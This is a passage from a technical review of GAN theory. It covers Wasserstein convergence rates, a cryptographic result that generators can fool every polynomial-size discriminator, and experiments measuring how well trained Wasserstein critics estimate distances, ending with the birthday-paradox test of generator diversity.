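$$W(P,Q)\lesssim d_{s+1}(P,Q)^{(s+1)/(2s+1)}$$

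The exponent is between 1/2 and 2/3 for every $s\ge1$ and does not depend on the dimension. In the one-neuron bound, which holds for all distributions, the exponent is $2/(d+3)$.

The optimal Wasserstein rate follows from this inequality. With $s=1$ and $d=20$, the weak distance from the real distribution shrinks like $m^{-3/22}$, and raising this distance to the power 2/3 gives $m^{-1/11}$.

A weak critic is therefore an advantage here. Because it can barely distinguish a list of samples from a smooth distribution, it does not push the generator towards the training examples. The generator class excludes such lists because its maps have bounded derivatives. Earlier estimators with the optimal rate had to smooth the training data explicitly, which required too much computation to be practical in high dimension.

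Stéphanovitch and colleagues mention a similar result by Puchkin and colleagues for the original GAN and the JS divergence. That result requires data that fill the whole space, because the JS divergence is uninformative for distributions on different surfaces.

Two papers study the same question for conditional distributions, where a generator must produce a different distribution for each value of some input. *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (2026) proves that a GAN is minimax optimal in a causal setting, assuming that the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the conditions. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (2026) studies the best achievable rates for conditional generation more generally.

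### How far the assumptions are from practice

The smoothness assumption is hard to check and probably false for many image datasets. The main theorem of Stéphanovitch and colleagues requires the data to form a single connected surface with no edges, corners or self-intersections, and the density on it to stay above a positive constant. A dataset of cats and lorries, with nothing in between, is not connected. The constants in the error rate also depend on the dimensions and on the bound on the derivatives, so the rate alone does not give the error for 50,000 images.

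The sample size also limits how large the networks can be. To reach the optimal rate, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions in each class can grow no faster than about $m^{d/(2s+d)}$. For a neural network, this logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With $m=50{,}000$, $d=20$ and $s=1$, the limit is about 19,000, ignoring constants, but networks trained on such datasets often have millions of parameters.

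One can also bound the critic's weights instead of its size. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* describes critics of arbitrary width whose weight norm may grow at most like $m^{(d+1)/d}$. But the rate it gives for the Wasserstein distance is again $m^{-1/d}$, the rate at which the training set itself approaches the true distribution.

Optimisation is the largest gap in the theory. The standard error decomposition either assumes that training finds the best generator against the best discriminator or simply adds $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives guarantees for regression that account for the training algorithm, but its GAN theorems do not account for it.

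A practitioner also cannot easily measure $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the difference between the inner maximum for the trained generator and the lowest inner maximum that any generator achieves. The loss during training is not the inner maximum, because the discriminator takes only a few steps at a time. Training a new discriminator to convergence against the finished generator, as Bai and colleagues did in their experiments, gives a better estimate of the inner maximum. But gradient ascent can stop short of the best discriminator, so this estimate is only a lower bound on the neural net distance, and a small value does not prove that the distance is small.

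## Generators that fool every discriminator of practical size

A stored list of images fools a discriminator only if the generator is larger than the discriminator, so a large enough discriminator with enough data should be able to detect it. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, this remedy does not always work. Even with unlimited data and a discriminator much larger than the generator, a generator can have a near-zero neural net distance from the real distribution and still be far from it in Wasserstein distance.

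Their theorem concerns targets that some constant-depth ReLU network can produce exactly, so a perfect generator exists. If such a target is diverse enough, in a sense defined below, there is also a bad generator that is a ReLU network of constant depth and polynomial size. The Wasserstein distance between its outputs and the target stays above a positive constant as the problem grows. Yet every discriminator whose size, depth and Lipschitz constant are polynomial in the number of noise coordinates has nearly the same average output on both distributions. The construction can make the difference smaller than any inverse polynomial chosen in advance.

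### Pseudorandom generators

The bad generator uses a pseudorandom generator, a fixed function that turns a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that looks random.

Suppose the seed is three bits $a, b, c$ and the output is the four bits $a, b, c, a\oplus b$, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. The seed 101 becomes 1011. Only 8 of the 16 four-bit strings can occur, and a simple test can check whether the fourth bit is the XOR of the first two. Every output of the generator passes, but only half of random strings do, so the test has an advantage of ½.

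A better generator hides its pattern, but no generator can hide it from every test, because a seed of $n$ bits gives at most $2^n$ outputs and a test that stores them all can accept exactly those strings. Cryptographers therefore require only that every polynomial-size Boolean circuit have negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), such generators exist exactly when there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

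Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if their total variation distance is negligible, and computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test separates them. A generator that stretches 50 bits to 200 reaches at most one in every $2^{150}$ of the 200-bit strings, so its total variation distance from uniform bits is almost 1, the maximum. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is still computationally indistinguishable from uniform bits.

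### Local generators as neural networks

A generator is $k$-local if each output bit depends on only $k$ seed bits, with $k$ fixed as the seed grows. Goldreich proposed a simple candidate that computes every output bit by applying the same small Boolean function, called the predicate, to the bits at $k$ randomly chosen seed positions. Only the seed is secret. Chen and colleagues assume that for some constants $k$ and $c>1$, a $k$-local generator stretches $n$ bits to at least $n^c$ bits and fools all polynomial-size circuits.

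They need locality because a ReLU network that imitates an arbitrary circuit can have a Lipschitz constant exponential in the circuit's depth. Such a generator would be more complex than the discriminators it fools. A predicate on $k$ bits, by contrast, takes only a network of constant size. If we write the bits 0 and 1 as +1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and

$$x_1x_2 = |x_1+x_2| - 1,\qquad |t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$$

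Repeating this step multiplies more bits together, and every predicate is a weighted sum of such products.

A secure generator also fools polynomial-size neural network discriminators. If such a network had a noticeably higher average output on the generated strings than on random ones, some threshold on its output would separate them too. A polynomial-size circuit could compute the network and apply the threshold, which would contradict the generator's security.

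### Why the outputs are far from the target

Take the uniform distribution over all strings of $d$ values ±1 as the target. The generator reaches at most $2^n$ of the $2^d$ strings. All but a fraction $2^{n-d}$ of the target's mass is therefore on strings that the generator never produces, and since two different strings are at least 2 apart,

$$W \ge 2\,(1-2^{n-d})$$

This bound counts only one changed bit per string. For $n=50$ and $d=200$, a random string has at most a 2% chance of being within 40 bit changes of a possible output, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 12.5. Two independent random strings are typically 20 apart in the same metric.

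### From bits to continuous data

Image generators take Gaussian noise and output real numbers, so Chen and colleagues convert both ends.

To convert the outputs, the construction reads each group of $t$ bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Eight random bits give 256 equally likely values, whose distribution is within 1/256 of uniform in Wasserstein distance. The construction then feeds these numbers into the network $H$ that produces the target from uniform noise. If some discriminator $f$ could tell the result from the target, then $f$ applied after $H$ would be a polynomial-size discriminator that tells the pseudorandom numbers from uniform ones.

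For the inputs, they pass each Gaussian number $g$ through a steep ramp,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g/\xi+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(g/\xi-1)-1$$

which equals −1 for $g\le-\xi$ and +1 for $g\ge\xi$. The result is a random bit unless $g$ falls within $\xi$ of zero. With 50 noise coordinates and $\xi=0.001$, at least one of them does so in at most 4% of draws. A smaller $\xi$ makes this rarer but raises the generator's Lipschitz constant, which is why the gap in the continuous theorem is an inverse polynomial and not negligible.

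### Diverse targets

A distribution is $(N,\beta)$-diverse if every distribution on at most $N$ points is at a Wasserstein distance of at least β from it. The theorem requires the target to be $(2^n,\beta)$-diverse for a constant β, where $n$ is the number of noise coordinates of the bad generator. A generator with $n$ random input bits has at most $2^n$ outputs, so its distribution is at least β from the target.

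The uniform distribution on the box $[0,1]^{200}$ easily meets the diversity condition, since no list of up to $10^{104}$ points comes within ½ of it. Chen and colleagues proved that random leaky ReLU networks produce diverse distributions with high probability if each layer is at least 1.1 times as wide as the previous one.

They call diversity a mild condition that any reasonable image distribution satisfies, because images do not cluster around a few examples, but the theorem needs more than that. If image data have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, $2^{100}$ well-placed points can come within roughly $2^{-100/20}$, or 1/32, of the data's overall width, so with 100 noise coordinates the theorem guarantees only a small distance. A shorter seed would increase that distance but also make the generator easier to break.

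### Which discriminators would succeed

The theorem does not cover discriminators of exponential size, because such a discriminator can store all $2^n$ generator outputs, about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit seed. More generally, an exponentially large network with one hidden layer can approximate every Lipschitz function, so the neural net distance for such networks is nearly the Wasserstein distance.

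Restricting the generators also avoids the problem. For the invertible generators of Bai and colleagues, a discriminator only slightly larger than the generator can invert it and compute densities. By contrast, under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient discriminator can recover the seed of a pseudorandom generator.

### Why the assumption is hard to remove

Chen and colleagues also showed that proving such a result without an assumption would be very difficult, even for much weaker discriminators. The difficulty already arises for an explicit generator that turns $n$ uniform numbers into at least a constant times $n\log n$ numbers, when the goal is to prove that no ReLU network of constant depth, with size slightly more than linear in the number of outputs, can tell its outputs from uniform numbers.

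Converting the generator's input and output to bits would give a pseudorandom generator that fools threshold circuits of about the same size as the discriminators. A gate in a threshold circuit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and a steep ReLU ramp can imitate it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the string $x$ is a possible output of the pseudorandom generator, and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit that computed $h$ would distinguish the generator from random bits, so no threshold circuit of that size computes $h$. The function $h$ is in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short, easily checked proofs, because a seed that produces $x$ is such a proof.

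This would be a new circuit lower bound. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth $D$ need at least $n^{1+c\theta^{-D}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, for constants $c>0$ and $\theta>1$. Chen and colleagues knew of no stronger bound.

Chen and colleagues also state that the result would imply TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of functions that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute, and NC¹ allows logarithmic depth with two-input gates. They cite *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits “Just Beyond” Known Lower Bounds* (Chen and Tell, 2018), which derives the separation from slightly stronger wire bounds for certain NC¹-complete functions, the hardest functions in that class. But $h$ is only known to be in NP, so the separation does not follow from the theorem that Chen and colleagues proved.

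Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ still appears to be open in early December 2026, although AI systems have settled several related questions. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The new bounds in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) apply to constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, which are weaker than threshold gates.

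OpenAI also proved a superlinear lower bound for checking that a list has no repeated entry, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extends it to ordinary Boolean circuits. The 1997 bound may therefore no longer be the strongest one for deep threshold circuits. However, the new bound cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs of entries at once, which puts the problem in TC⁰.

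### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested Goldreich's construction with 50 seed bits, 200 output bits and the predicate $x_1x_2x_3\cdot(x_4\wedge x_5)$, where ∧ means AND. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell the outputs from uniform random strings. Throughout training, all four had a higher loss on fresh samples than pure guessing would give.

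This is evidence about trained networks of that size more than about security. A short program can break an instance this small. The AND term takes the same value three times out of four, so each output bit usually equals the XOR of three known seed positions, up to a fixed sign. The program picks 50 independent output bits, solves the linear equations for the seed as if all 50 followed this rule, and checks the result against all 200 bits. About one try in 20 million succeeds, so the attack takes minutes on a laptop. The number of tries grows exponentially with the seed length, so the attack does not contradict the assumption, which concerns long seeds.

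### The assumption in late 2026

No one has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would also prove P ≠ NP. The evidence for their existence is that several broad families of algorithms, including linear-algebraic and sum-of-squares methods, provably fail to break Goldreich's construction. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) strengthens the case by showing, for any predicate, that if these functions are hard to invert, then related functions with shorter outputs are pseudorandom.

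Recent attacks have ruled out some local generators. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) breaks a prominent predicate, which combines an XOR with a majority vote, in polynomial time and with constant locality. But the attack works on specially built sets of seed positions, whereas Goldreich's are random. D’Antona, Méaux and Ünal (2026), in *On the Common Bias of Majorities*, attack generators of large locality, which the theorem does not use. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, recover seeds for a family of constant-locality predicates, which affects how long a seed must be in practice. None of these attacks rules out every local generator, and the theorem needs only one that is secure.

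In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many constraints on three yes-or-no variables each, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. The result bears on local generators because finding a seed is a $k$-SAT problem. Each output bit rules out some settings of its $k$ seed bits, and each ruled-out setting is one constraint. The 50-bit instance above becomes 3,200 constraints on 50 variables.

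The new algorithm therefore inverts every local generator in subexponential time, but that time is still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives it as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $m$ constraints. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the exponent is still $n^{1-o(1)}$, whereas a polynomial-time attack would need an exponent of order $\log n$. Chen and colleagues assume security only against polynomial-size circuits, so their theorem is unaffected. Subexponential attacks on local generators with superlinear stretch were also known before 2026. Nothing changes in practice either, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and constraints.

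### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what happens as the seed grows without limit. It gives no bound for a particular pair of networks, such as a generator with 100 noise coordinates and a discriminator with 10 million parameters.

It also proves only that bad optima exist. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is unlikely to reach such generators, and suggest that its dynamics may steer away from them.

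The failure would not look like mode collapse either, because a generator with a 100-bit seed can have up to $2^{100}$ different outputs, so a user would practically never see a repeat. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether Wasserstein distance is too strict a goal. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generated samples from real ones, the generated samples should work equally well in any application that runs in polynomial time. But this defence requires the generator to pass every efficient test, and GAN training applies only one network of fixed size.

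## What trained Wasserstein critics measure

The theorems so far concern the best critic in a class, but a Wasserstein GAN trains its critic for only a few gradient ascent steps per generator update. Several groups have compared the scores of such critics with exact Wasserstein distances and found that the scores estimate the distance poorly. This may not harm the generator, because its update depends only on the critic's gradient.

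### Keeping the critic 1-Lipschitz

A critic with no limit on its slope can keep widening the gap between its average scores on real and generated data by scaling up its output. If its slope can reach $K$, the largest possible gap is $K\cdot W$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, so this gap gives the distance only when $K$ is known.

Weight clipping leaves $K$ unknown, because it depends on the architecture as well as on the clipping range, and that range needs tuning.

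The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues is based on a property of the optimal critic $f^*$. If an optimal transport plan moves mass between $x$ and $y$, then $f^*$ must change by exactly $\|x-y\|$ between them, since otherwise its gap would be less than the plan's average transport distance. Because $f^*$ is 1-Lipschitz, it must therefore have a slope of 1 along the whole segment. The optimal plan is unknown, so the algorithm pairs real and generated samples at random, picks a random point on the segment between them, and subtracts $\lambda(\|\nabla f\|-1)^2$ at that point from the critic's objective, usually with $\lambda = 10$.

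This penalty discourages steep slopes but does not forbid them. Suppose $f^*$ has slope 1 everywhere and the critic is $s f^*$. Its gap is $sW$ and its penalty is $\lambda(s-1)^2$, so the objective is largest at

$$s = 1+\frac{W}{2\lambda}$$

With a gradient penalty of λ = 10 and a distance of 40, the best critic is three times too steep and scores 120. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) cites a proof by Milne and Nachman that maximising the penalised objective solves a different problem, congested transport.

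Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A fully connected ReLU network with such weights is 1-Lipschitz, but these networks cannot represent some useful 1-Lipschitz functions. Suppose the generator always outputs 0 and the real data are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance is 1, and an optimal critic is $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two layers of this network have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a norm of √2, so normalisation turns $|x|$ into $|x|/2$, which gives an estimate of ½. No spectrally normalised ReLU network with one hidden layer gives a higher estimate, however wide it is.

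Anil, Lucas and Grosse avoided this loss by keeping the weight matrices orthonormal and replacing ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs within small groups. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz and can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

### Two numbers that a score could estimate

Stanczuk and colleagues distinguish two targets for the critic's score on a batch of real samples $\hat P_{\text{real}}$ and generated samples $\hat P_G$. The oracle estimate uses the critic $f^*$ that is optimal for the two populations:

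$$\mathbb E_{\hat P_{\text{real}}}[f^*]-\mathbb E_{\hat P_G}[f^*]$$

The batch estimate uses the critic that is optimal for the batch itself:

$$\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb E_{\hat P_{\text{real}}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\hat P_G}[f]$$

The oracle estimate, averaged over batches, equals the true distance. The batch estimate is never smaller than the oracle estimate. In the earlier example of a perfect generator of Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions, the true distance is 0. On batches of 64, the oracle estimate is typically within 0.006 of 0, while the batch estimate is above 1.1.

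The distance reading needs the oracle estimate. A trained critic could in principle come close to it, since it learns from many batches.

### Scores against exact distances

Stanczuk and colleagues tested a Wasserstein critic with the generator frozen. They trained it with gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, on random batches of 64 from each of two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A linear program gave the exact Wasserstein distance between the sets, 41.21. They divided the critic's score by the steepest slope they observed between real and generated samples, to correct for a Lipschitz constant above 1.

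The normalised score was about ten times too small. Changing the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and architecture still left it far below 41.21. The critic's task is harder in ordinary GAN training because it gets at most about ten updates before the generator changes.

Two features of the test weaken it as evidence against critics. Dividing by the steepest slope lowers the estimate for a critic that is steep in one small region, even if its slope is right elsewhere. Also, both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were random draws, the population distance is 0 and the 41.21 is entirely sampling error. To reach it, a critic would have to learn which of the 20,000 images belong to which set. The critic went through each set about 1,900 times, so it had the opportunity to learn this. But a critic that fails to memorise two samples of the same distribution may still measure the difference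 between real and generated images.

Sampling error is much smaller in two dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on a mixture of eight Gaussians and computed the exact distance between 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points at every iteration. At the end of training, this distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss. Both numbers were small by then, and the exact distance between two finite samples is above 0 even for a perfect generator, so part of the ratio may come from sampling error rather than from the critic.

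An earlier study, *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models* (Pinetz, Soukup and Pock, 2019), used only 500 CIFAR-10 images per set and trained on all of them at every step, which removes the noise from batches. Stanczuk and colleagues point out that the critic in a Wasserstein GAN must instead learn about a large distribution from many small batches.

Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, measured the batch estimate instead. They split each dataset in two, trained a critic for 500 steps on batches of 64, and compared its score on 100 new pairs of batches with the exact distance between them. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected critic was off by 27.3 on average with weight clipping and 27.1 with gradient penalty, nearly the whole distance between two such batches. But if the split was random, both parts come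 from the same distribution, so a score near 0 is about right by the standard of the oracle estimate.

### A critic that measures the batch distance well

Mallasto and colleagues also tested a critic that needs no Lipschitz constraint. It uses the c-transform of a function $f$,

$$f^c(y)=\min_x\big(\|x-y\|-f(x)\big)$$

and the duality formula

$$W(P_{\text{real}},P_G)=\max_f\ \mathbb E_{P_{\text{real}}}[f(x)]+\mathbb E_{P_G}[f^c(y)]$$

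By the definition of $f^c$, the sum $f(x)+f^c(y)$ never exceeds $\|x-y\|$. The objective is therefore at most the average distance under any transport plan, whatever $f$ is. For a 1-Lipschitz $f$, the c-transform is simply $-f$, and the formula becomes the usual one. (Stanczuk and colleagues print the definition of $f^c$ with the opposite sign.)

In training, the minimum is taken over only the real images in the current batch, which takes little compute but makes the result depend on that batch. On the CIFAR-10 test, the average error fell from about 27 to 1.5.

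When Mallasto and colleagues trained generators on CelebA, the c-transform critic again followed the batch distance closely, but the generated faces were blurry and looked like averages of clusters of faces. The gradient penalty gave a poor estimate of the distance but the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues confirmed this at higher resolution, with an architecture based on StyleGAN, a widely used image generator. They also reported that the loss with gradient penalty did not fall as the images improved.

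The generator's gradient may explain why the faces blur. Suppose $x_j$ is the real image that attains the minimum for a generated image $y$. Then $f^c(y)=\|x_j-y\|-f(x_j)$, and gradient descent on it moves $y$ straight towards $x_j$ in pixel space. A later batch contains other real images, and the gradient then pulls the same output towards one of those. All pulls have the same strength, so they cancel where the unit vectors towards the competing images sum to zero. This happens at the geometric median of the images, the point with the smallest total distance to them, which is a blur for faces in different poses.

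Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, of all distributions on $k$ points, the one closest to a dataset in Wasserstein distance sits on the centres found by geometric k-medians clustering, which places $k$ centres to minimise the average distance from a data point to its nearest centre. This holds because no transport plan can move a data point a shorter distance than to its nearest centre, and moving every point to its nearest centre gives the average distance that k-medians minimises.

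The theorem compares the $k$ points with the whole dataset, but training compares them with a random batch, a case Stanczuk and colleagues left open. The CelebA distances described earlier, where cluster centres scored better than real faces, are consistent with the theorem.

### Is pixelwise distance the problem?

Stanczuk and colleagues then tried to remove the other possible causes of the blur. To reduce sampling error, they used the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance with a regularisation strength ε. With ε = 100, the divergence between two Gaussian samples in 20 dimensions was close to 0 at 500 points. To remove error from an imperfect critic, they computed the divergence exactly for each batch and backpropagated through the computation, using a method from Fatras and colleagues. The generated CelebA faces were still blurry and lacked variety at every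 ε from 0.01 to 100.

Stanczuk and colleagues concluded that the problem is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, on which all these methods rely. For example, if an image's columns alternate between black (0) and white (1), shifting it by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, though a person would hardly notice. A uniform grey image differs from the original by only ½ at every pixel, so it is half as far away as the shifted copy. They found similar cases among real photographs, where a slightly altered copy was further from the original than an unrelated picture was. They suggest measuring distance between the internal features of an image-recognition network instead.

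The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. The Wasserstein distance between populations is zero only for a perfect generator, even when it uses pixel distances. A poor ground distance matters when the generator cannot reach zero, because the choice of ground distance then determines which imperfect generator has the smallest Wasserstein distance. All of these experiments compared batches, so none shows how the population distance would behave. A heavily regularised divergence is easy to estimate partly because, like the linear critic, it is weaker, so its small sampling error does not mean that it separates sharp faces from blurry ones.

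### Critics tested on their gradients

Korotin and colleagues measured what the generator actually uses. This needs pairs of distributions for which the optimal critic is known, and sets of images will not do, because the optimal critic's gradient may be undefined or ambiguous at isolated points. They therefore started from a critic and built the distributions around it. The critic is

$$u(x)=\min_{n}\big(\|x-a_n\|+b_n\big)$$

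which is the lower envelope of $N$ cones, or funnels, with centres $a_n$ and heights $b_n$. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere. From almost any point $x$, the function falls at exactly this rate along the straight line to the centre of the lowest cone. The construction draws $x$ from a first distribution and slides it some way down this line to a point $T(x)$, which gives a sample from the second distribution.

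Since $u(x)-u(T(x))=\|x-T(x)\|$, the difference between the averages of $u$ under the two distributions equals the average distance that $T$ moves a point. The difference is at most the Wasserstein distance $W$ because $u$ is 1-Lipschitz, and the average distance moved is at least $W$ because $T$ is a transport map, so both equal $W$. The exact distance is therefore an average over samples. If the first distribution has a density and every point moves, the gradient of the optimal critic is unique at almost every sample.

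Korotin and colleagues made such pairs in 2 to 128 dimensions, with 4 to 256 funnels. They also made image pairs. The first distribution came from generators trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, with a little noise added, and the second was a distorted version of the first that stood in for the generated samples.

The next table shows some of their results. The cosine measures how well the critic's gradient lines up with the true one, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The first two columns of numbers are for the CelebA pair with 16 funnels, where the true distance is 29.78. The last column is for 128 dimensions and 256 funnels.

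| Method | Estimated distance, CelebA pair | Cosine, CelebA pair | Cosine, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 64.4 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Spectral normalisation | 78.8 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| c-transform over the batch | 2.6 | 0.14 | −0.54 |
| Exact transport between 4,096 samples of each | 53.5 | 0.25 | 0 or below |
| Learned transport map | 41.2 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

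No method computed the distance reliably in high dimensions, but several found a useful direction. The gradient penalty reached a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 on all four image pairs.

The critic's overestimates closely follow the formula for the soft penalty. Because $u$ has slope 1 almost everywhere, the formula predicts a score of $W+W^2/20$ for λ = 10. For the CIFAR-10 pair with a true distance of 18.82, the predicted score is 36.5 and the measured score was 36.2. For the CelebA pair with a true distance of 58.24, the predicted score is 228 and the measured score was 212. The other two scores were 10% and 13% below the prediction. The critic's main fault on these images is therefore that its gradient is two to four times as long as it should be. Adam, the optimiser that most GANs use, rescales gradients, so a constant factor has almost no effect on the generator.

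The critic trained with spectral normalisation had a different fault. It scored 78.8, but a 1-Lipschitz critic could not exceed the true distance of 29.78 by more than sampling error, so this critic was not 1-Lipschitz. The likely reason is that the usual method normalises a convolution's table of weights, which does not guarantee that the convolution is 1-Lipschitz when applied to a whole image.

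### Do Wasserstein GANs work because they fail?

Stanczuk and colleagues attribute the success of Wasserstein GANs to their failure to approximate the Wasserstein distance. The gradient results support this for the batch distance. The c-transform approximates that distance best but has the least useful gradient of the network methods in the table. In 128 dimensions, its gradient points more against the true direction than along it, so a generator that followed it would at first move away from the real distribution.

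The critic with gradient penalty is a poor measure of distance, but the gradient results suggest that it can still help reduce the distance between the populations. If every generated sample moves a small step along the critic's gradient $\nabla f$, the distance changes at a rate of $-\mathbb E[\nabla f\cdot\nabla f^*]$. The cosine has the same sign as $\mathbb E[\nabla f\cdot\nabla f^*]$, so the distance falls whenever the cosine is positive. Mallasto and colleagues trained with a small fully connected critic and found that its scores fluctuated widely under weight clipping and gradient penalty, yet the exact distance between real and generated batches fell consistently.

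There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The generator cannot move its samples freely, because they all depend on the same parameters, and two gradients that are similar in image space can produce different parameter changes after backpropagation. Korotin and colleagues also trained each critic on a fixed pair of distributions until its cosine stopped improving, with 20,000 steps for the gradient penalty on images, whereas a GAN typically allows five critic steps per generator update. They ran each test only once, did not test the critics inside a GAN, and note that their funnel-shaped critics may not resemble those that arise in training.

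### Separating the causes of error

The error in a critic's score can come from the network class, the sample or the optimisation, and the experiments differ in how well they separate these sources.

Spectral normalisation provides the clearest evidence about the network class, as it failed to recover the known critic even in two dimensions. In the same tests, orthonormal weights with GroupSort did about as well as the gradient penalty. Small architectural choices can matter just as much. Korotin and colleagues found that a final tanh layer reduced the cosine on their benchmark to about 0, because tanh confines the output to between −1 and 1 and the optimal critic has to vary over a much wider range.

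Sampling error dominates when a method treats each batch as the whole distribution. Exact transport between 4,096 samples uses no network or training, but its gradient was still useless in high dimension.

Mallasto and colleagues trained critics for 500 steps on two fixed sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images. The exact Wasserstein distance between the sets is 24.78. With gradient penalty, the estimate was 3.6 after training on batches of 64 and 11.1 after training on all 512 images at every step. The network and the data were the same, so the difference comes from training. In a longer run, the critics with weight clipping and gradient penalty had still not fully converged after 15,000 steps. A c-transform critic with the same network reached 24.77 on the same two sets. This does not prove that the network can represent a near-optimal 1-Lipschitz critic, because the c-transform supplies the critic's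 values for one of the two sets.

The soft penalty is a fourth source of error. Even with a perfect optimiser, unlimited data and an unrestricted network, the critic would overestimate the Wasserstein distance, because the penalised objective has a different maximum.

*Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) sets separate requirements for how well the critic class approximates the optimal critic and how close training comes to maximising the critic's objective. Zhao warns that the Wasserstein objective does not guarantee that a neural critic is optimal.

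Applied work can be less careful. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) fits a weighted mixture of control groups to a treated group's outcomes, and states that the gradient penalty ensures that the critic approximates the Wasserstein distance. Korotin and colleagues found good gradient directions, but this offers little reassurance here because the method relies on the critic's values, not its gradient. The slope of the objective with respect to each control group's weight depends on the critic's average score for that group.

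## How varied the outputs of trained GANs are

A trained critic's score is an unreliable measure of distance, so researchers have also examined the generated samples. By Corollary 3.2, a generator that produces only a finite list of images can pass every discriminator of a given size. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test of whether trained generators have such a small support. It needs only a few hundred samples and a person to look at them.

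### The birthday paradox test

Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365. The chance that no pair does is about $e^{-253/365}$, or one half. In the same way, $s$ draws from $N$ equally likely images form about $s^2/2$ pairs, so

$$\Pr[\text{no duplicate}] \approx e^{-s^2/2N}$$

The probability that a batch of $s$ samples contains no duplicate falls to one half at $s \approx 1.18\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the support size. So if half of all batches contain a duplicate, $N$ is about $0.72\,s^2$, which Arora and Zhang round to $s^2$.

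A generator fed with continuous noise almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so the test counts near-duplicates. A program draws a batch and picks out the 20 most similar pairs, a person checks whether any of them show the same image, and the process repeats with a new batch. For faces, Arora and Zhang measured similarity by the distance between pixel values, which works because the photographs are centred and aligned. For CIFAR-10, they used the distance between an image classifier's internal features. A crude similarity measure can miss duplicates, which makes the estimate of variety too high, but the human check rules out false matches.

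Uneven probabilities, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Two draws from a distribution $P$ coincide with probability $\sum_x P(x)^2$, and the test estimates the inverse of this sum, an effective number of images. This number equals the support size only when all images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that outputs one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from a huge collection. Its effective number is at most 100. About half of all batches of 17 contain that image at least twice, so the squaring rule gives a support of about 290. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling.

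Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. That is fair, but it is a different failure from a short list, and a repeated image alone does not show which of the two has occurred. (Their second theorem claims to turn the frequency of duplicates into a limit on the number of images that carry nearly all the probability. Their own example contradicts it. Their first theorem, which says that a small support makes duplicates likely, is sound once the share of probability in its exponent is squared.)

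### The results of 2017 and 2018

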